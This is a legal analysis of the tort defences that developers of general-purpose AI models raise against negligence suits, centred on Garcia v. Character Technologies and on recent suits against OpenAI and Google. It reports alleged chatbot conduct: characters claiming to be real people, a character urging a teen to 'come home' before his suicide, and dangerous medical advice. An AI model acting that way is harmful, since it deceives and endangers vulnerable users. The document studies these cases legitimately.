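# Tort doctrines that block negligence suits against developers of general-purpose AI models

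## What a negligence suit must prove and where each defence applies

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully injures them. It covers harms such as car crashes, medical mistakes, defective machines and defamation. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. Legislatures can change it, but it can apply to a new technology without a new statute.

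General-purpose AI models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The same model can write software, discuss a symptom or answer customer-service questions. People who say these models harmed them or a relative are now suing the developers, the companies that train the models and release them or sell access to them. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the only tort liability that clearly applies to developers under existing law is ordinary negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care when one had a legal duty to take it. Developers respond with older legal rules, using each to contest a different part of the claim.

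### The elements of negligence

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a July 2026 lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often along with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. To win in negligence on those facts, he would have to prove five elements.

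- Duty: OpenAI owed him a legal obligation to take reasonable care about this kind of harm.
- Breach: OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have, for instance in testing how the model answers people who describe symptoms.
- Factual cause: but for that failure, he would have escaped the injury. If he would have stayed at home anyway, or if earlier treatment would not have helped, the claim fails.
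- Proximate cause: the failure and the injury are closely enough connected, which usually means that the injury is a foreseeable kind of result.
- Damage: he suffered an injury for which negligence law gives compensation. An embolism qualifies. A user who read the same advice and ignored it has no claim, however careless the developer was.

Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that some courts treat the two kinds of cause as one and so count four elements. The claimant must show that the case is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires.

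The judge decides whether a duty exists. The jury usually decides breach and, according to Gould (2022), generally decides causation too, as a question of fact. This division matters to developers because a jury's verdict decides one case, while a ruling of "no duty", in Choi's account, puts a whole category of claims outside negligence law.

Strict liability removes the element of breach. The claimant must still prove cause and damage, but the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that developing the most powerful models could conceivably join them, but that courts are quite hesitant to lengthen the list. Products liability, which covers defective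 products, is also partly strict, but whether an AI model counts as a product is an open question. The usual argument for strict liability is that it pushes the party with the best information to use it. Choi replies that developers may not know how to prevent these harms at reasonable cost, in which case strict liability punishes them without drawing out any useful knowledge.

### Breach and the Hand formula

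The best-known account of reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision about a sunken barge. In January 1944 men from a tug readjusted mooring lines in New York harbour and did it badly. Six barges broke loose together, and one of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the empty deck. He reduced the question to three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

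B < P × L

Suppose a chatbot holds 40 million conversations a year about prescription drugs, and one in every 4 million ends in a serious injury worth $1 million in damages. The expected harm, P × L, is then $0.25 per conversation. A check that caught every dangerous answer would cost the developer $3 million a year, so B is $0.075 per conversation. The check costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If the check caught only one dangerous answer in five, it would prevent $0.05 of expected harm per conversation for the same $0.075, and the developer could leave it out without being negligent.

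Real cases seldom include such figures, and Hand offered the algebra tentatively. He decided the case on the short January days, the heavy wartime traffic and the fact that the accident happened during working hours. On those facts he thought it fair to require an attendant aboard, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The formula still helps predict what the parties will dispute. A claimant will produce evidence that the danger was known and the fix was cheap. A developer will answer that the fix would also have blocked many useful answers, which raises B. Ramakrishnan considers it an advantage of negligence that it can give weight to a model's benefits to people other than its developer and customers. He fears that stricter rules would suppress those benefits.

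Industry practice is also evidence, though it is not conclusive for either side. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance is not a complete defence, because a whole industry's standards can be too low. Choi expects courts to require developers to use common techniques but not cutting-edge research. He thinks it is harder to define "reasonable" development practice, because software engineers have debated it for years without agreeing and early AI standards have been too vague to help much.

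### The general duty about physical harm

A claimant with a physical injury has an advantage in establishing duty. California's rule, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, except so far as the injured person brought the injury on himself or herself (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714*). Similarly, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, courts presume a duty if the defendant's conduct creates a risk of physical harm and no duty otherwise (Stapleton, 2009). A developer whose model contributes to a physical injury therefore needs a special reason to escape the duty. The duty does not come from a contract, so a developer can owe it to people who have never heard of the company. The presumption is much weaker for purely financial or emotional harm, which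 negligence law protects people against only in narrow circumstances.

*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) illustrates what counts as creating a risk with the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid the collision, but an onlooker at the corner owes the pedestrian nothing, even if the onlooker could shout a warning. A developer would prefer to be treated like the onlooker, particularly where a user did the immediate damage.

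*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) is California's leading modern decision on the duty to protect others from harm. Three young athletes sued the sport's governing bodies for failing to protect them from sexual abuse by their taekwondo coach. Justice Kruger wrote for the state's supreme court that the old contrast between acting and failing to act is imprecise, and that courts should ask whether the defendant's entire conduct created a risk of harm or made an existing one worse. If it did, the ordinary duty applies. Otherwise, the claimant must find another basis for a duty, such as a special relationship, which gives the victim a right to expect protection or gives the defendant an ability to control the wrongdoer. Examples include the relationships between schools and students and between employers and employees. Even then, the court may limit the duty on policy grounds, such as the burden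 on the defendant and the availability of insurance.

Much therefore depends on whether releasing a model, with the safeguards it had, "created" the danger. The Restatement does not settle this because, as Stapleton points out, it never defines what it means to create a risk.

### From developer to bystander

Several parties may stand between the developer and the injured person. Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients, then sells the tool to a hospital. The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is a deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product or service. The nurse who types in the symptoms is the user. The patient is effectively a bystander, with no part in the arrangement and perhaps no knowledge of it. Each company has a contract with the next, but the patient has no contract with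 the developer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts such a patient with a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car, and argues that a sound liability regime must consider how much control each victim had.

The chain can be shorter. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so there was no separate deployer between it and the pastor. One hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues doesn't involve a user either. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. When the chain is longer, the developer can blame each additional company or person in it.

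Length also affects foreseeability, and so does the nature of the model. A company that makes a model for driving cars knows roughly whom the model might injure and how. A general-purpose model has more uses than its developer could list, many of them chosen by deployers and users after its release. Whether an injury was foreseeable then depends on how broadly one describes it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (October 2026) reports a suit in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Few people would have predicted that exact sequence, but it is easy to predict that some users would follow bad medical advice.

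The broader description has good support in the case law. Choi writes that the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. He therefore gives little weight to the argument that a model's own unpredictability excuses its developer, though he finds it stronger when someone else's retraining has made the model behave very differently. Developers' own publications can also count against them. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that has published such a finding can hardly call that kind of misuse unimaginable. But judges have a lot of discretion in applying the concept of foreseeability, which van der Merwe and colleagues call "somewhat nebulous and pliable". They observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding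 the defendant liable seems unfair.

States also disagree about which element of negligence foreseeability belongs to. In *Palsgraf* (1928), New York's highest court held that a railway owed no duty to a woman waiting on a platform because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Arizona long used foreseeability in deciding duty too, as its supreme court recalled in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), but has since stopped. Steenson (2023) finds that some courts still consider foreseeability under duty, while others have removed it, as the Third Restatement recommends. A judge can end a case against a developer at the start on foreseeability if it is part of duty, but the question will usually go to a jury if it falls under breach or proximate cause.

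### The stages of a suit

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant alleges what happened. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts), arguing that the law provides no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. OpenAI filed one in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (September 2026), the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

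If the motion fails, the case goes on to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. This may be the claimant's first look at the developer's internal test results. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial because the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. *Summary Judgment and Demurrer*, a California Court of Appeal guide for people bringing appeals, gives the example of a traffic light. If all the evidence shows that the light was green, no trial is needed to decide its colour. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or a settlement.

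A claimant who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved anything. The judge has decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over her son's suicide. A federal judge let the negligence claim proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before anyone had decided whether the company was careless. Many of the rulings on AI developers so far are similarly preliminary, so they are much better evidence of which defences can stop a suit at the outset than of who would win at trial.

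The table below sorts the defences by the element they challenge and by type of claimant. A business customer is a company that pays for the model or for a service built on it. A stranger with a financial loss might be a café that loses a day's sales because another firm's AI agent has crashed the local payment network. Some defences come from outside negligence law and don't challenge any element. One is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from suits over content that other people supply. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers text a model generates itself.

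| Defence | Element it attacks | Claimants it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not create the danger and had no special relationship requiring it to warn or protect | Duty | Mainly bystanders whom a user harms |
| Nobody could have foreseen this harm or this victim | Duty in some states; breach or proximate cause in others | Bystanders and strangers most; users and business customers after an unusual use |
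| The developer took reasonable care | Breach | All four |
| The harm would have happened anyway | Factual cause | All four, especially users who say they relied on an answer |
| A later act, such as a crime or a suicide, cut the link (superseding cause) | Proximate cause | Bystanders; users who harmed themselves, and their families |
| The loss is purely financial (economic loss rule) | Duty, or damage in some courts' reasoning | Business customers and strangers with a financial loss |
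| The claimant was careless too | None; it reduces or bars compensation | Mainly users and business customers |
| The claimant accepted a disclaimer, a damage cap or an arbitration clause | Sometimes duty; otherwise the amount of compensation or the right to go to court | Users and business customers |
| The model is not a product | None; it attacks a products liability claim brought alongside negligence | Users and bystanders |
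| Section 230 protects the developer | None; it is an immunity under federal statute | Potentially all four, where the claim rests on what the model wrote |

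## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app is not a product, that the US Constitution protects its output as speech, and that they owed her son no duty of care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward. At that stage she had to accept the allegations as true, so the facts in her order of 21 May 2025 are Garcia's version.

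### The facts alleged

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a language model that could hold open-ended conversations. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Shazeer and De Freitas left that November, formed Character Technologies and launched the app about a year later. Its characters stuttered to show nervousness, and many insisted, when users asked, that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. That month the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both founders.

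Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in sexual terms, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with the character, which urged him to come home to it. He then died by suicide. His mother sued that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

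### Duty, and the claim that failed

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

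Conway found a duty on the other ground, that the defendants had created a risk. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a duty arises whenever a human activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. A later Florida case adds that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia's complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, some of them based on concerns raised inside Google. Conway concluded that the defendants had created a foreseeable and controllable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public".

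The ruling helps claimants because it treats the release itself as the risky conduct. That makes a developer more like a driver who must avoid a pedestrian than an onlooker who could have shouted. But Conway spent only a few sentences on this point, and she relied on allegations about what the defendants knew. Another developer could argue that it had not been warned, and Character Technologies could have contested the alleged facts later in the case.

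Garcia also claimed that the companies had failed to warn her. They replied that she had not alleged that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. Conway knew of no authority that required such an allegation, and found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. The law professor and blogger Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a parent who never opened the app might not have seen a warning in it.

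The one claim Conway dismissed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, this claim typically requires offensive physical contact. The defendant must also have directed outrageous conduct at the claimant, or at a close relative in the claimant's presence. Sewell's conversations took place on his devices without his mother's knowledge, so parents in her position will struggle to bring this claim for their own distress, though they can still sue over the child's death.

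### The app as a product

Florida's strict liability rule covers defective "products". The state's supreme court took the rule from the Second Restatement of Torts, which lists examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts usually don't count ideas, words and images as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the harm she alleged came from its expressive content.

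Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing company's app was a product. The claimant there alleged that the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him, and his claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. Garcia likewise complained that Character.AI lacked age checks, tools for reporting problems and any way to exclude indecent content, and that its characters had human mannerisms.

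She still had to address the fact that Sewell's harm came through conversations. She answered that those conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning could prove too much. Every answer a chatbot gives is possible only because of how someone designed the chatbot, so if that were enough, none of its output would be treated as ideas and expression.

Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app communicates, and that design choices are part of the developer's expression. This seems too strong for age checks, which one can describe without quoting any conversation. His argument is stronger against the complaint about human mannerisms, since a chatbot's "Uhm" is part of its text. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, and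 that an app without them therefore could not be defective. A month later, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks on pornographic websites. The ruling weakens his categorical claim but does not settle the question for chatbots.

The distinction matters even more for general-purpose models. A claimant such as the Florida pastor, who says that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice, is complaining mainly about content. To use the *Garcia* approach, he would have to identify a missing feature, such as a system that recognises emergency symptoms and tells the user to call a doctor. Google relied on this distinction in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used its Gemini chatbot. *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company argued that the complaint mentioned design but really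 concerned the chatbot's output. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google also called a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" unsuitable for products liability.

### What product status changes

If a chatbot is a product, the claimant can sue in strict liability and doesn't have to prove carelessness. How much this helps depends on the state's test for a defective design. California's test, set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), favors claimants. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

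Suppose a chatbot has no system for detecting users who are planning to harm themselves. In an ordinary negligence suit, the claimant must show that a reasonable developer would have built one. Under the second California test, the developer would have to justify leaving it out. This helps the claimant a great deal when the developer holds the relevant evidence. The advantage is smaller in states that follow the Third Restatement, because the claimant there must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, which is close to proving negligence.

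Strict liability also covers more defendants and claimants. It can apply to sellers and component suppliers as well as the company whose name is on the product, and Florida extends it to bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures.

If the model is not a product, the claimant loses these advantages but can still sue for negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and predicts that the negligence claims in such cases will depend on causation. A service provider that creates a risk of physical injury must take reasonable care, as a manufacturer must. The defence that a model is not a product therefore blocks a suit outright only when the claimant has no negligence claim, perhaps because the developer took reasonable care.

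### Precedents on books, risk scores and apps

The classic precedent against product status is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the book's contents were not a product. It also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The ruling on duty is therefore the greater obstacle for claimants.

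The analogy between a chatbot and that book is limited because Putnam distributed a text that other people had written, while a developer trains the system that composes each answer. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It said software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A claimant could argue that a model calculating a drug dose is closer to the chart, though one that discusses the ethics of drug use is closer to the book.

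*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved technology closer to a chatbot. New Jersey judges used a statistical score, developed by a charitable foundation, to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers alleged that a man released with the score's help had murdered her son. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the score was not a product under the state's statute because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, and because information and recommendations are neither tangible property nor similar to it. The decision is not binding precedent, but the reasoning about information and recommendations would also apply to a language model that advises a professional.

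On the other side, claimants rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died when their car ran off a road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the design encouraged dangerous driving, and the Ninth Circuit let their negligent design claim proceed. The claim did not rely on anything a user had posted. But the court decided only that federal immunity did not protect Snap, and left open whether Snapchat is a product for the purposes of strict liability.

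Claimants have extended this approach in the suits alleging that social media platforms addict children. In November 2023 a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and held that some of the alleged defects were similar enough to defects in tangible property to support products liability claims. A month earlier Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of the parallel state cases, had rejected the products liability claims but let the claimants sue for negligence.

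One of the state cases then went to trial. TikTok and Snap settled beforehand (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction*, 2026), leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded the young woman who had sued them $6 million, even though she had lost the argument about products. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it is good evidence that plaintiffs can use negligence in place of strict liability.

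Some lawyers see a trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the social media reasoning to standalone AI systems, and Morrison Foerster titled its analysis *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. But *Garcia* is a preliminary order from one trial judge, which is thin support for so broad a conclusion. Developers still contest the point. OpenAI has argued in three suits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One of the complaints alleges that OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as a product, as Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. The European Union has settled the question with legislation that expressly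 counts software as a product.

### Google as supplier of a component

Google did not run Character.AI, so Garcia argued that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration caused the defect that did the harm.

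Conway found it enough at this stage that Garcia alleged Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that Google's specialised chips and cloud service were necessary to build and run it. By contrast, the same federal court had held in 2006 that a seat manufacturer did not substantially participate in making a car just because it had designed the seats with the carmaker. Conway also explained that if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied anything. She compared this to a maker of generic drugs that copies a brand-name company's label.

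Judge Conway also let a second theory against Google proceed, that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. The internal research on LaMDA's dangers made it plausible that Google knew. Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack because their services were open to everyone on the same terms. She wrote that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' specific needs.

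A Google spokesperson disputed this account in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, saying that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google did not create, design or manage the app. Goldman adds that evidence of later safety improvements could have undermined the finding about Google's knowledge. He also fears that the component ruling could make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for what others build with it, and that model makers would respond by using their models only in their own products.

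However, the facts alleged against Google were unusual. Few developers employ a deployer's founders before and after the launch, or provide the deployer's computing power. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of businesses on standard terms has a good defense against the participation theory. That defense is weaker if the developer fine-tunes the model for one customer or helps design the safeguards.

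The other theory, that the component itself was defective, would threaten ordinary suppliers more. A claimant would have to show that the model was dangerous before the deployer integrated it, for example because it tended to encourage users' delusions in any setting. If the model was safe for general use and became dangerous only because the deployer removed its safeguards or gave it an unsuitable task, the developer can blame the integration.

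### Models released without a sale

Developers do not always sell their models. Some publish a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Others give consumers free access or use a new model internally before releasing it.

Products liability can apply even when a product is free. Character.AI was free to use, with a paid tier at $9.99 a month. The Third Restatement covers commercial distribution other than sales, such as leases and free goods that promote the supplier's business. A company that publishes model weights to attract customers to its cloud service might therefore count as a commercial distributor. A university that publishes them for research probably would not. *Rodgers* supports that conclusion because the foundation's tool did not meet the commercial distribution requirement.

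Open weights also complicate the *Garcia* rule on components. Publishing a research paper resembles the public technology that Conway excluded, but releasing weights looks much more like supplying a part, because downloaded weights can become the main working part of someone else's product. But a developer that offers the same file to everyone and has no contact with the people who use it can hardly be described as participating in their designs.

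If an experimental model used only inside a company escapes and damages other people's machines, strict liability for defective products is a poor fit, because the company supplied no product to anyone. Negligence still applies if the company carelessly created the danger. The same is true of open weights that contribute to a physical injury. Florida requires control over the risk, and the developer had full control when it decided what to publish and what testing to do first, even if it argues that it could no longer control the model afterward.

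### Negligence without a defect

So far negligence has looked like the claimant's fallback. But if a model counts as a product, a court might allow a negligence claim only where the product was defective. The California Supreme Court considered that restriction in August 2026 in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, where Groban (2026) wrote for five of the seven justices.

Gilead sold an HIV drug called TDF, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved in 2001. It had also invented a related compound, TAF. The claimants believed that a two-week trial with 30 patients, 20 of them on TAF, confirmed that TAF worked as well as TDF with less risk to kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and brought it to market in 2015. The claimants alleged that the company had delayed TAF to protect sales of TDF until the TDF patent had nearly expired. Gilead denied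 knowing that TAF was safer. The claimants conceded that TDF was not defective, but argued that Gilead had negligently kept the safer drug from them.

The Court of Appeal had allowed the claim in 2024 under California's general duty of care, but the Supreme Court reversed. Groban wrote that decades of cases had defined a manufacturer's duty as supplying defect-free products, and that the claimants' theory would let them avoid the established tests by calling the manufacturer unreasonable. He left open whether a negligence claim could ever succeed without a defect. He assumed for argument's sake that a broader duty existed, then held that policy required an exception for decisions about whether and when to bring a safer drug to market.

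The two main considerations were foreseeability and the effect on research. Early trials cannot reliably establish that one drug is safer than another, so the harm from delay was not foreseeable in the relevant sense. The FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs in the second phase of testing advance to the third. A duty might also discourage useful research, because a company that never studied a backup drug would have no early results for claimants to use against it.

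The justices differed on how much to leave open. Chief Justice Guerrero would have held that a negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product always requires a defect. Justice Kruger, joined by two colleagues, shared much of her scepticism and stressed that the majority had assumed a broader duty only for argument's sake. Justice Evans dissented, calling the result "sweeping immunity" for drug companies that deliberately delay safer drugs. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers*, the reasoning depends heavily on the alternative having neither completed large-scale human testing nor obtained FDA approval.

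A developer could cite *Gilead* if a claimant accepted that the current model was reasonably safe but complained that a safer one was released too late. Groban gave a similar example, a carmaker blamed for not introducing automatic emergency braking sooner, but did not decide it. Few claimants will concede that the current model was reasonably safe. They will argue that it was defective because a safer design was available, a kind of claim Groban expressly preserved.

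The policy reasons also apply only partly to AI developers. A developer can often test a new safeguard on large numbers of conversations within days, and it generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to deploy it. Evidence that the safeguard works may therefore exist long before an injury. A developer that has replaced an entire model is in a position closer to Gilead's, since the new version may be safer in some respects and worse in others.

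To argue that the plaintiff must prove a defect, a developer has to accept that its model is a product, and so risks strict liability. If it persuades the court that the model is a service, it escapes strict liability but loses its best argument for requiring a defect. In California it would then face the general duty of reasonable care, which has policy exceptions that do not depend on how the court classifies the model.

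### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting free speech. It can defeat a private lawsuit because a court order to pay damages is government action. Some categories of speech, such as defamation and incitement to imminent violence, get less protection or none. Character Technologies argued that the case resembled earlier suits over harmful music, films, television and video games, which courts had dismissed.

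The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway agreed that it could raise this right on their behalf, much as a beer seller in an earlier case could challenge a law that discriminated against some of its customers. The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway thought the company had listed analogies to video games and social media without explaining why they fit. She wrote that video games receive protection because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

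Conway found more guidance in Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" has made a human choice to exclude a message. Conway considered Character.AI's output closer to that situation than to an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision. She was therefore "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she did not rule out that it could be.

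Critics found this unpersuasive. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology does it. Goldman made the same point and added that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He also objected that Barrett's opinion is not binding law, and that Conway had ignored an Illinois ruling that relied on the First Amendment to reject similar addiction claims over the game platform Roblox.

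The critics are right that the reasoning has a gap. If the right belongs to the listener, it is unclear why a human must have chosen each message. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had constitutional rights.

Even so, calling the output speech would not end every suit. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice over careless advice, even though the advice is given in words. The music and film cases concerned works offered to the public, while a chatbot answers one person about that person's own situation. Courts have not yet settled which comparison is better. If they choose the media cases, the First Amendment would block negligence claims as well as strict liability claims, making it a much more serious threat to claimants than the argument that a chatbot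 is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim of the Florida State University shooting has asked the court to reject the First Amendment defence.

### The refused appeal and the settlement

A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. An exception allows an early appeal on an important and disputed legal question if the answer could end the litigation sooner. Character Technologies asked to appeal the speech ruling under this exception. FIRE, the digital rights groups CDT and EFF (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025), and the trade association NetChoice supported the request. NetChoice warned that uncertainty about the constitutional status of AI output could deter investment.

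Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her. Some of Garcia's allegations, such as the lack of age checks, did not obviously depend on whether the output was speech.

The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to court documents reported by ABC 17 News, but the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. There was no trial or appeals court ruling.

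Other judges may follow the order if they find it convincing, but they are not bound by it. It still helps claimants in settlement negotiations because it shows that a well-pleaded suit can get past these defences at the outset.

### Section 230

Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, the federal immunity for online services. Under that statute, no provider of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service can lose its immunity by helping to create the harmful content.

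Chatbot developers have trouble with that definition, though they can argue that a model only recombines text other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Human authors also rearrange words and patterns they have encountered, and nobody treats their work as someone else's. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring contends that the statute's protections do extend to generative AI platforms. In *Does Section 230 Protect AI?*, Brown favours letting courts work out the details, partly out of concern that the legal risks would otherwise be too great for smaller companies.

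The immunity is most plausible when someone else wrote the harmful material, as when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or a user writes a character's opening message. Character.AI let users create and share characters, but Garcia alleged that these characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company would be at least partly responsible for what the characters wrote.

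Claimants can also avoid the Section 230 issue by suing over design, as the parents did in *Lemmon*. The Ninth Circuit held that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe app was separate from its role as a publisher. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a shift in how claimants frame their claims rather than a general retreat from Section 230. Focusing on a missing safeguard instead of a harmful sentence therefore helps a claimant against the product, free-speech and immunity defences.

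A developer that claims a chatbot's output as its own speech weakens any claim to Section 230 immunity, because it comes close to admitting that it is the content provider. Goldman suggests that this may explain why Character Technologies relied on its users' right to listen, which let it avoid taking a position on who had created the messages.

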